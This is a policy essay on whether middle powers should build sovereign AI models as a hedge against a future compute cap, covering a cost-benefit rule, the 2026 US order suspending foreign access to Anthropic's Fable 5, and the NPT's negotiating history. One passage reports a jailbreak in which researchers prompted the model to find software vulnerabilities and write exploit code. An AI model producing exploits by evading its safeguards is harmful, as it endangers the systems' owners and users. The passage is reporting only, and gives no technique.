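Training keeps getting more efficient, so a determined state can always build last year's model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, who work on cybersecurity and AI at the University of Surrey, a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than ten million in 2026. If a treaty sets its limit well below the frontier, an older model may be good enough.

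Reaching the frontier is far harder. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and is projected to reach $1 billion to $3 billion for a leading model in late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the 2026 capital investments of five American technology companies at more than $700 billion in total, and judges that scattered national projects in the low billions are unlikely to change much. Woodward and Rogoyski say that no state other than the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

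Most programs also depend on the countries that would write the rules. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. If the US government wanted to keep a country among the have-nots, it could often do so by blocking chip sales to that country.

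A program is therefore most likely to succeed where the line is low. But a low line also makes success less valuable, because many states can cross it and the leaders remain far above. It would take an unusual treaty to give a government both a good chance of entering the better class and a large reward for doing so.

### Is there cheaper protection?

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a portfolio that costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars: domestic facilities that can run open-weight or licensed models, legal control over data, models adapted to national languages, and people who can operate it. The portfolio would protect a state fairly well against a ceiling on training, since downloaded weights would keep working, but less well against a chip quota. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, adds that a group of allies could share one developer somewhat behind the frontier, such as France's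 Mistral, as a fallback if a supplier cut them off.

The history of satellite navigation gives reason to doubt that governments will settle for so little. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite its alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski infer that the possibility of denial alone is enough to make even allies duplicate a system. However, they put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars, a fraction of what a competitive frontier project would cost.

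Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot*, written within days of the June shutdown, that the cheaper option of backing a fast follower, a developer that stays some months behind the frontier, is useless as insurance. If Washington withholds the best models, a second-rate one is no substitute, and the gap widens because the leaders use their best models to build the next ones. If Washington keeps selling access, the state could simply buy it instead of building its own model.

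Leicht's argument is strong if countries are racing, but a cap would weaken it. If the leaders could not train larger models, a modest national model would fall behind more slowly and hold its value longer. A free open-weight model would hold its value just as well, though, which is a problem for the hedging argument. A government would have to show that its own model was better than the best one it could download, or that it had reasons not to trust the foreign one.

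### The decision rule

These considerations fit into one inequality. A government should build if:

p × q × L + B > C

Here p is the chance of a cap that would freeze the hierarchy, q is the chance that the program moves the state into the better class, and L is the loss from have-not status. B is the value of the program's other benefits, such as better public services, and C is the program's cost. The product p × q × L is the expected loss that the program avoids.

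Suppose a program costs $10 billion and brings $6 billion in other benefits, so its value as a hedge must cover the remaining $4 billion. If the government puts the chance of a cap at 10% and the chance that the program changes the country's class at 20%, the hedge has a 2% chance of paying off. The loss it would avert, L, must then exceed $4 billion ÷ 0.02, or $200 billion. A country with a trillion-dollar economy would lose that much if have-not status cost it 1% of its output every year for twenty years, ignoring discounting and growth.

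| Change to the example | L must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $200 billion |
| Chance of a cap is 20% | $100 billion |
| Chance of changing class is 5% | $800 billion |
| Cost is $11 billion | $250 billion |
| Other benefits are worth $9 billion | $50 billion |
| Other benefits are worth nothing | $500 billion |

The required loss depends on the difference between C and B, so small errors in the budget have large effects. A 10% cost overrun raises the required loss by 25%. In practice, p and q matter more because nobody can estimate them well. A treasury might know the cost to within a factor of two and still not know whether the chance of a cap is 2% or 20%. The required loss is $1 trillion at 2% and $100 billion at 20%.

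If the program's ordinary benefits, B, are at least as large as its cost, C, the government should build whether or not it expects a cap, so an observer can't infer from the program whether the government is hedging. Motives are hard to infer even in the original example. Ordinary benefits cover 60% of the cost there, so the program is not mainly a hedge, yet the government would not build it without the threat of a cap.

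The rule compares building with doing nothing, which overstates the program's benefit. If open-weight models and a modest data center would remove half of the loss, the program can prevent only the other half. In the example, L would then have to exceed $400 billion to justify the program.

### Why talk of a limit speeds up building

Without a deadline, a state that is behind does well to wait. Suppose that a model would cost $100 million to train today. If the compute required halves every eight months, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, the same model costs about $35 million a year from now, so waiting saves $65 million. But if there is a 10% chance that a cap arrives within the year, waiting also risks missing the cut-off date. The government should then build at once if having the model in time would spare it a loss of more than $650 million. At a 50% chance, a loss of $130 million is enough.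 (This leaves out whatever use the government would get from the model in the meantime.)

Talk of a limit can therefore speed up the programs the limit is meant to stop. This closing-window effect requires only a belief that a cap may be coming, so a failed bill or a leaked draft treaty could set it off. The reasoning resembles an older argument about war. Leicht notes that states sometimes attack because they think their window to compete is closing. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a paper from the AI safety organization Conjecture, predicts that a superpower that sees its chances are shrinking may strike the leader's AI program. A middle power that hurries to finish a data center is responding to the same kind of pressure, but much more mildly.

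Even without a cap, delay makes the most ambitious projects more expensive because the frontier keeps advancing. Leicht told the podcast producer 80,000 Hours that an allied frontier project costs about $100 billion more for every six months of delay.

More national programs would in turn make a limit harder to agree on. Each one adds a site to inspect and a government that wants an exemption for something it has just paid for. Safety advocates seem to recognize this. Leicht reports that many have hesitated to support European data centers and models because these might add another party to the race. As the chance of a cap falls, the programs lose value as hedges, but governments that have already paid for models have no reason to delete them.

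Sovereign AI programs could also help bring about a pause. The research group Forethought argues that stronger middle powers could press the United States and China to pause or slow down. The middle powers would have to want a pause more than they want to protect their own programs. Negotiators could also remove the incentive to rush by choosing a cut-off date earlier than the start of talks, so that nothing a state built during them counted. The states still building would probably object and demand more concessions in return for signing.

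### Pooling, importing or choosing a patron

Few states can afford to build alone, but Leicht estimates that a group of democracies could reach the frontier for about $500 billion over four years. He would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and allow Britain, Japan and South Korea to join. About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centers to hold them would take $275 billion to $300 billion of the total. Another $65 billion would go to staff, many of them recruited from American laboratories, and $80 billion to keeping the support of voters and affected industries. He calls his figures informed guesses.

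The project would need American chips that Washington might refuse to sell. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", a threat to withhold lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips that the American industry needs. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that superpowers could probably replace such foreign suppliers within a handful of years, which would weaken the threat. The shield might still last long enough, since Leicht expects a frontier model about two years after the project launches if things go well. If a cap took effect sooner, the coalition would have spent a huge sum and have no frontier model to keep.

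If the project has a 50% chance of success and its other benefits are ignored, the decision rule justifies spending $500 billion against a 10% chance of a cap only if the coalition expects to lose at least $10 trillion from have-not status. Against a 50% chance of an American cut-off, a loss of $2 trillion would be enough. Leicht's case rests on the cut-off, and he still thinks the project will probably never happen. In a short reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls Leicht's essay the best on the subject but worries that it amounts to a case for doing nothing.

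Four months before the shutdown, Leicht and Ball had urged middle powers not to build models at all in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026). These states have working industries and bureaucracies that AI could transform, and Leicht and Ball think they could even lead in adapting frontier AI to those uses. The plan depends on access, which Leicht proposes to secure through compute-for-access deals, in which a country hosts data centers for a foreign developer and gets guaranteed use of its models in return. He distinguishes three risks. A supplier could raise prices, which competition between vendors deals with, or ration a scarce service, which varied sources of computing power help with. It could also cut a country off, and nothing fully removes that risk.

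Under a training cap, a country that follows this advice could keep using the best existing models only as long as someone sold them. Forethought also advises against building models, but it wants middle powers to back up such deals by being willing to send their chips to China instead, and eventually by demanding kill switches on American data centers.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a more desperate choice, which it terms "Vassal's Wager". A middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it wins the race to superintelligence. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must win, keep control of what it builds, avoid a devastating war on the way, and then respect its ally's sovereignty even though nothing would force it to. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80% chance, all four would hold about 41% of the time. Chatham House takes a more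 favorable view of allying with a superpower today, describing the UAE as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Both judgments can be right, because the UAE's bargaining power depends on Washington still needing its money and electricity.

### Why a state that cannot win may want the cap

Conjecture starts from the same premises but concludes that a middle power that can't win the race and would be at the winner's mercy should try to stop it. With the campaign group ControlAI, it has proposed an agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of AI services from them. A country that pursued dangerous research would face escalating sanctions, up to complete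 economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defense.

Under the proposal, a cap would keep the leader's advantage roughly where it is. Without one, that advantage may grow until it is overwhelming, so a state far behind may well prefer to remain a have-not under a cap, even though both outcomes are bad for it.

That preference doesn't remove the motive to build. L measures the gap between the two classes once a cap exists, so a government could campaign for a cap and still hurry to become a have before it takes effect. But if its program makes the cap less likely, it has to count that as a loss. Suppose a cap would be worth $500 billion to the state even as a have-not, and the program reduces the chance of one from 10% to 9%. The lost percentage point is worth $5 billion, half the cost of the program. In the earlier example, L would now have to exceed $500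 billion instead of $200 billion.

Leicht says Conjecture and ControlAI are honest about what a ban led by middle powers would take, but he considers the plan impossible to sell. He says it has no way to back out and rewards any member that defects. Washington could offer one member chips and model access in return for leaving, and the others would have to keep sanctioning the country that supplies most of their AI.

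## What governments have said and done

If governments are building AI models as a hedge against a compute cap, some officials should mention a coming limit when they explain why they are building, and spending should rise after a supplier denies access or someone proposes a serious limit. States with a national program should also resist limits more than states without one, since they have more to lose. The public evidence on these points is uneven, partly because no government has yet had to accept or reject a compute cap.

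### The reasons officials give for building

On June 17, 2026, Stanford researchers and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on why countries want sovereign AI. The resulting memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, names dependence on foreign suppliers as a main motive. Middle powers and emerging economies also worry about foreign companies extracting value from them, concentrated markets, and political subordination. Cross-border dangers, such as large cyberattacks, biological threats or rogue AI agents, have received little attention in these debates. Many governments see them as remote, or as less urgent than economic growth and access to the technology.

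Few of these governments seem to want self-sufficiency, which most experts consider unfeasible. The organizers expect countries to combine guaranteed access to foreign AI with some domestic capacity, homegrown or adapted from foreign open models, in case that access fails. The domestic capacity would be a hedge against losing a foreign supplier, and the memo does not mention compute caps or treaties.

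Governments' low interest in catastrophic risk also weakens the hedging argument indirectly. Proposals for a cap are based on fear of catastrophe, so a government that finds this fear far-fetched will probably put the chance of a cap treaty near zero. Under the decision rule given earlier, that makes the hedge nearly worthless. The organizers think attitudes could shift if powerful models spread and cause serious harm, for example to critical infrastructure. Governments would then have more reason to expect a cap, but also more reason to want one.

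This is second-hand evidence about what governments think, because the participants came from civil society, industry and universities. They met five days after the US government had cut foreigners off from two leading AI models, when dependence was a widespread concern. But the memo also draws on longer-running research at both institutions.

When India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, the government promised technological sovereignty, skilled jobs and global competitiveness in its announcement on PMIndia, the prime minister's website. In February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described a second phase focused on research, wider use of AI and help for small businesses, according to TelecomLive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026). The European Commission presented a plan in early June 2026 to reduce Europe's dependence on American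 technology, and Canada published its own AI sovereignty plan a day later, according to PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026).

China has come closest to describing AI in terms of haves and have-nots. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for all countries to have "equal rights" to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that hold other countries back. The obvious target at the time was American chip controls, which Washington had tightened that same week, but a Chinese diplomat could use the same words against a compute cap that left the United States ahead.

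A few public statements can't show that no official has a cap in mind. A government planning to have a finished model before treaty talks would be unwise to say so, because other negotiators could propose an earlier cut-off date. Jobs and national languages are also easier to explain to taxpayers, and may be sincere reasons. Governments can hide their spending less easily than their motives, and in June 2026 the United States gave other governments a sudden reason to spend.

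### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on June 9, 2026. The company considers the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. The Canadian government had gained access to Mythos through Glasswing only about a week before the order, according to BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*.

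On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive, which came from the Commerce Department according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of the company's models, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because it could not sort its users by nationality, the company switched both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available. Stanciuc noted in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips.

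The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. InfoQ (2026) cites reporting that Amazon's security team flagged this to the White House. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, foreigners lost access to a product and could still get the ability that worried Washington from other models.

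The administration suggested from the start that the block might be short. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would soon return to general release. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

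By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

Foreign customers lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks, but they did not all get Mythos 5 back. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, from Fox Business, reported commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that exporters no longer needed a license for either model. Yet Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, found in early July that only the original Glasswing participants could use Mythos 5 and that India was still waiting. Gupta describes this as an export restriction that Washington had kept, while Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on adding partners. In either case, India could not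 buy access to the model. BetaKit asked Anthropic and Canada's cybersecurity agency whether Canadian organizations had regained access to Mythos, but had no answer when it published.

OpenAI was involved as well as Anthropic. DW reports that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A government that was relying on a second American supplier in case it lost the first had reason to reconsider.

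### Plans made before the order and after it

Allied leaders reacted within days. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed overreliance on a few models. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*, 2026). He also compared the danger to the systemic risks behind the 2008 financial crisis (Stan, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, 2026). *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Euronews, 2026) included the phrase "wake-up call". Martindale reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) that leaders feared arbitrary American rules could cut off their projects.

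But the order cannot have caused the sovereignty plans of Canada and the European Commission, because both were published about a week earlier. Carney was repeating a conclusion the government had already reached. The order may have made the plans easier to fund or defend, but that effect would be smaller and much harder to measure.

India's response is hard to separate from plans already under way. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) described an immediate debate about self-reliance. By June 15 the government had asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy, according to an Economic Times report relayed by Kumar in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. A day later Business Today (2026) linked the government's support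 for more than 12 AI startups and consortia to the need for independence after the ban. But that support came from the existing IndiaAI Mission, and the government's Press Information Bureau had already reported in February that 12 Indian models were in development.

The largest figure in the Indian debate, 500 billion rupees a year (about $5 billion), came from Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of the software company Infosys, and was never a government commitment. Pai was calling for about 24 times the annual budget of the IndiaAI Mission, which has 103.7 billion rupees over five years. The government began reviewing the mission after the order, but officials said they had made no final decision on its structure or funding, according to TelecomLive's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion*.

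India was already planning a bigger second phase. In January 2026, Vaishnaw announced that "AI Mission 2.0" would follow within about six months with significantly more money, Deccan Herald reported. Outlook Business' *Explained* had earlier described talks about doubling the mission's budget to about 200 billion rupees. If India now announces a much larger program, the order will look like the cause even if ministers had decided on the increase months earlier.

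India's spending on its AI mission was slow before the order. According to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the government budgeted 20 billion rupees for the mission in the 2025–26 financial year, then cut its estimate to 8 billion. It budgeted 10 billion for 2026–27. With the 0.2 billion spent in the first year, the reduced estimate and the new budget come to about 18 billion rupees over three years, less than a fifth of the five-year total. Leaving so much money unspent suggests that the government was not racing to finish a model before a cut-off date. These figures also provide a baseline for the budget due in February 2027, the first full one since the order, where any real response should be visible.

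On July 15, a month after the order, India's cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees for a semiconductor program called Semicon 2.0, about 12 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). The money is for chips, not models, and the finance minister had already signaled a second semiconductor program in February, according to India's World's *Budget 2026 and AI*. The program could hedge against a chip quota only if Indian factories eventually make advanced AI chips and a treaty lets India keep them.

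Model development has continued too. On July 22 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) also reports that the mission had approved 9.3 million hours of chip time for 237 projects, which its 38,000 chips could supply in about ten days. If every chip matched an H100 and ran at 40% efficiency, the approved time would amount to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice the training compute of Switzerland's Apertus. In November the mission released two Indian foundation models, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). They came out less than five months after the order, so work on them may well have begun before it.

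The clearest change after June was India's search for substitutes. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said India wanted access to Mythos but could not wait for it. The ministry had started testing critical software with other AI models, which Krishnan rated at 60–70% of Mythos's capability. Gupta reports that the ministry was also speeding up work on Indian frontier models. Indian companies were considering Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they could run on machines in India.

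Some officials seemed less interested in building models than before. Those who discussed the review of the IndiaAI Mission pointed out that tens of thousands of open-source models already existed, so the question was "no longer simply about creating another model". They wanted to secure infrastructure and data, and to train people who could evaluate AI systems. These priorities are a sensible response to an unreliable supplier, but they don't fit the hedging argument, because a state that expected treaty negotiators to classify countries by the models they owned would want to own one.

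The Stanford workshop's organizers found that governments in Europe, the Gulf and the Indo-Pacific have announced many projects, but that a number of these lack clear funding or technical expertise. Announcements are therefore a poor measure of how much governments are hedging.

### Reactions to American chip rules

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 resembled a compute cap more closely than the Fable order did, because it would have capped chip imports for most countries. It put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the EU commissioners for technology and trade, issued a joint statement of concern the day the rule was published. They argued that letting the whole EU buy chips without limits was in America's economic and security interest. They were asking for better treatment under the rule and did not threaten to build an alternative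 to American chips.

Four weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced InvestAI, an effort to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centers called gigafactories. The timing fits the hedging argument, but two other events in those four weeks could each have prompted a European response. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which rivaled leading American models, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project. The Commission also kept its gigafactory plan after Washington abandoned the quotas in May 2025. This suggests that the quotas weren't the main reason for the plan, although a later president could bring them back.

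Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which gave them computing power they could not legally import. A newer US rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, would expect the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

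Moonshot's difficulties would also affect other countries, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in early December. Suppose a new Kimi model is three months behind the best closed models when it comes out. If its successor arrives six months later, the older model will be nine months behind by then, and if the successor takes a year, it will be 15 months behind. Other laboratories might fill the gap, but a rule written to slow China could still leave India or Brazil with a weaker free alternative, which would strengthen the case for national models there.

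It is too early to see a spending response to the November rule. China's reaction will be hard to interpret because China was already trying to replace American chips and is in its own race with the United States.

### How far a supplier's cut-off resembles a cap

A government can build its own AI after a supplier cuts it off, but a training cap would forbid building after the cap took effect. Building after a cut-off shows that a government wants a substitute for what it lost, but not that it would have built in advance of a treaty.

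The two also differ in how much warning they give. Anthropic shut its models down on the evening the letter arrived, so governments had no time to prepare. Treaty talks would probably take months or years, and everyone would know about them, so governments would have time to finish a data center and bargain for better terms. The Fable order ended after 18 days, whereas a conditional halt might last for decades. A short outage can't justify a project that takes years, so the weak spending response in 2026 may understate what governments would do if they expected a permanent limit.

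The order deliberately applied to foreigners, and the United States did not consult them. The workshop's organizers say much of the foreign reaction was alarm that the United States had a "kill switch" for AI models. Even Anthropic, which protested, agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a transparent and fair legal process. Under a negotiated cap, the United States would accept limits too, and other states would see the terms before signing. Some governments that resented the order might accept such a cap, though an agreement that gave only the United States and China a veto would probably draw the same complaint.

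The episode is better evidence of limits that a supplier imposes on its customers than of a worldwide cap. The Diffusion Rule and the Fable order both relied on American export law, and Washington withdrew both. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that access to American technology is unreliable without expecting a worldwide cap. But any models or chip stocks it built for that reason would still count as existing ones if a cap came later. The United States may therefore have encouraged other countries to hedge against a cap when they meant only to protect themselves from the United States.

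### Whether states with national programs resist limits

No international text of 2026 has presented governments with a hard choice about computing power. In New Delhi in February, the host government produced a declaration that AI's benefits should be shared. *India's AI ambition faces structural limits*, an opinion article in The Tribune, objects that the text is voluntary and has no reporting requirements or verification. In the debate around the declaration, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI, while the UN argued for coordinated oversight and warned that developing economies risked exclusion without shared access to computing power. The article cites an estimate that about $3 billion could provide meaningful access, which is less than half a percent of what five American technology companies are investing this year.

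On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

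On November 30, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain has its own sovereign AI program and set aside up to £500 million for it in 2025.

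| Government | Its own AI effort | Position on limits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Home of the leading closed-model companies | Rejected global governance in New Delhi; did not sign the Paris Call |
| China | Home of the leading open-weight companies | Did not sign the Paris Call |
| Britain | Sovereign AI Unit | Proposes the Manchester Compact |
| France and Canada | Support for private developers such as Mistral and Cohere | Signed the Paris Call |
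| India | 20 selected model proposals | Hosted the voluntary New Delhi declaration |

Britain, France and Canada all pay for AI at home and are asking for more international rules. This conflicts with the hedging argument less than it first appears to, because the rules they want would barely limit their programs. A country can disclose incidents and invite outside testers while training the largest model it can afford, and Burnham's call for human control would do little to restrict a national chatbot.

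The comparison also lacks a proper control group, which would be similar states without programs. Most of those states have not signed the Paris Call or explained why they haven't. Wealth and alliances could also explain the pattern, since rich democracies are more likely both to fund AI and to join a French or British initiative.

The United States, the strongest of the leaders, has refused to discuss global governance. This also complicates the fear that the leaders would write a treaty to protect their position. A low cap would preserve the American lead, so Washington might be expected to support one if it wanted to freeze the hierarchy. The likeliest explanation for its refusal is that the administration expects to extend its lead and sees any common rule as a constraint on doing so.

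The EU's negotiations over its AI Act provide better evidence that national developers make governments resist rules. In November 2023, Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy had agreed on a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products rely. They preferred codes of conduct written by the companies themselves. France had Mistral to protect and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both promising but still small developers that had lobbied against strict rules.

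The three governments gave way within months. Under the final law, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, secure it and report serious incidents. Mistral could accept those duties and keep training larger models, which a cap at the same threshold would have prohibited. No European government has yet had to decide whether to agree to such a cap.

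## The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its disarmament promise

Most governments long ago accepted a restriction on nuclear weapons that is harsher than a cap on AI training. The NPT has 190 parties, and 185 of them have promised not to acquire weapons that the other five may keep. In return, the 185 got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. The five still have nuclear weapons, and anyone who doubts that a conditional halt on AI would ever end can cite that as a precedent.

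### How the treaty sorts states

Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which had first tested a bomb only in October 1964.

The treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off date, so no government could rush a test to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. An AI treaty could also set its cut-off in the past. The drawback is that no state can qualify later. A state that first tested after 1966 can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which means giving up its weapons.

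| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | May not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them | May not make or receive nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | No inspections required | Must accept inspections of all their nuclear material |
| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear energy, and a duty to share technology | The same |
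| VI | Must pursue negotiations on disarmament | The same |
| X | May leave on three months' notice | The same |

The treaty sets no limit on how many weapons the five may own, so its closest match in the earlier compute example is the quota on the follower alone. Even the MIRI draft would restrict the leaders more than that. Article I's ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so one of the five may help another with its weapon designs, as the United States has long helped Britain.

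Article III puts the burden of verification on the have-nots. Each must conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, and bring it into force within eighteen months of starting talks. No party may export nuclear material or specialized equipment to a have-not unless the inspections cover it. Article IV offsets this by recognizing an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and requiring parties that can help others develop it to do so.

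A party may leave under Article X if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It needs nobody's consent, and no article obliges it to give up facilities that it built as a member. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a State Department analyst noticed before the treaty was finished that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", withdraw and quickly build a bomb. The MIRI draft's exit rules are meant to close the equivalent gap for AI.

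Changing the treaty is much harder than leaving it. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the states that ratify it. The states without nuclear weapons therefore cannot vote to impose a deadline for disarmament. They can hold a conference every five years to review the treaty, and the original text also provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long it should last.

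### How governments made the bargain

The treaty began as a simpler exchange of promises, envisaged in a UN resolution that Ireland sponsored in 1961. States with the bomb would not pass it on, and states without it would not acquire it. Serious negotiations had to wait until late 1966, when the United States and the Soviet Union settled their differences over plans for a shared NATO nuclear force, according to *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015), a study of how Article VI came about.

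By then other governments had attached conditions, which General Assembly resolution 2028 of November 1965 set out as five principles. The treaty should have no loopholes, strike an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, be a step toward disarmament, contain workable provisions, and leave regions free to ban nuclear weapons on their own territory. For the next two and a half years, the non-nuclear states based their main argument on the demand for balance. They argued that if they gave up an option others had already used, the nuclear powers should give something up in return.

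Most of the bargaining took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, where France had a seat but stayed away. In September 1965 the eight members that belonged to neither Cold War bloc called for a treaty "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and reduce stockpiles. *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ford, 2007) points out that they did not ask for those steps to be part of the treaty itself. Christopher Ford was an American envoy on nonproliferation when he wrote it, so he was defending his own government's position, but the record supports him on this point.

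On August 24, 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty. The drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, as a statement of intent, and left the article on inspections blank because the two countries had not agreed on one. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a yearbook chapter on 1967, records what other governments asked for. The requests of four of these governments show how much a state without nuclear weapons could get.

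| Country | What it sought | What it obtained | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | An end to weapons production by the nuclear powers, security guarantees, and a right to make nuclear explosives for peaceful uses | A Security Council resolution on security, outside the treaty | Abstained in 1968 and never joined |
| Brazil | The same right to peaceful explosives, and a firm commitment to halt the arms race | Article V, a promise of low-cost access to peaceful explosions using the nuclear powers' devices | Abstained in 1968 and joined in 1998 |
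| Sweden | A test ban, an end to production of bomb material, and inspections that would gradually extend to the nuclear powers' civilian plants | IAEA inspections, but only for the have-nots | Voted in favor |
| Mexico | Binding articles on peaceful uses and disarmament in place of statements in the preamble | Much of Article IV, and the wording of Article VI without specific measures | Voted in favor |

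India and Sweden had both proposed package deals that tied nonproliferation to particular disarmament measures. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain replied that insisting on such measures would make a treaty impossible. Jorge Castañeda, Mexico's ambassador, accepted this and told the committee that demanding specific measures from the nuclear powers in the near future would amount to opposing the treaty. Sweden also conceded the point, and the talks turned to making a general commitment sound credible.

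Castañeda supplied the phrase that solved the problem, a duty to "pursue negotiations in good faith". He had attached it to a list of specific goals. The superpowers dropped the list and added the phrase to their draft in January 1968. The wording was final by March 11. Castañeda called the duty an "imperfect obligation".

Washington then tried to prevent further Mexican amendments in the General Assembly but only partly succeeded. The Assembly endorsed the treaty on June 12, 1968, by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions, according to a note in the American Society of International Law's 1969 reprint, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The IAEA reprint of the vote lists India, Brazil and France among the abstainers. Although France was in the privileged class of nuclear-weapon states, it did not join until 1992, the same year as China.

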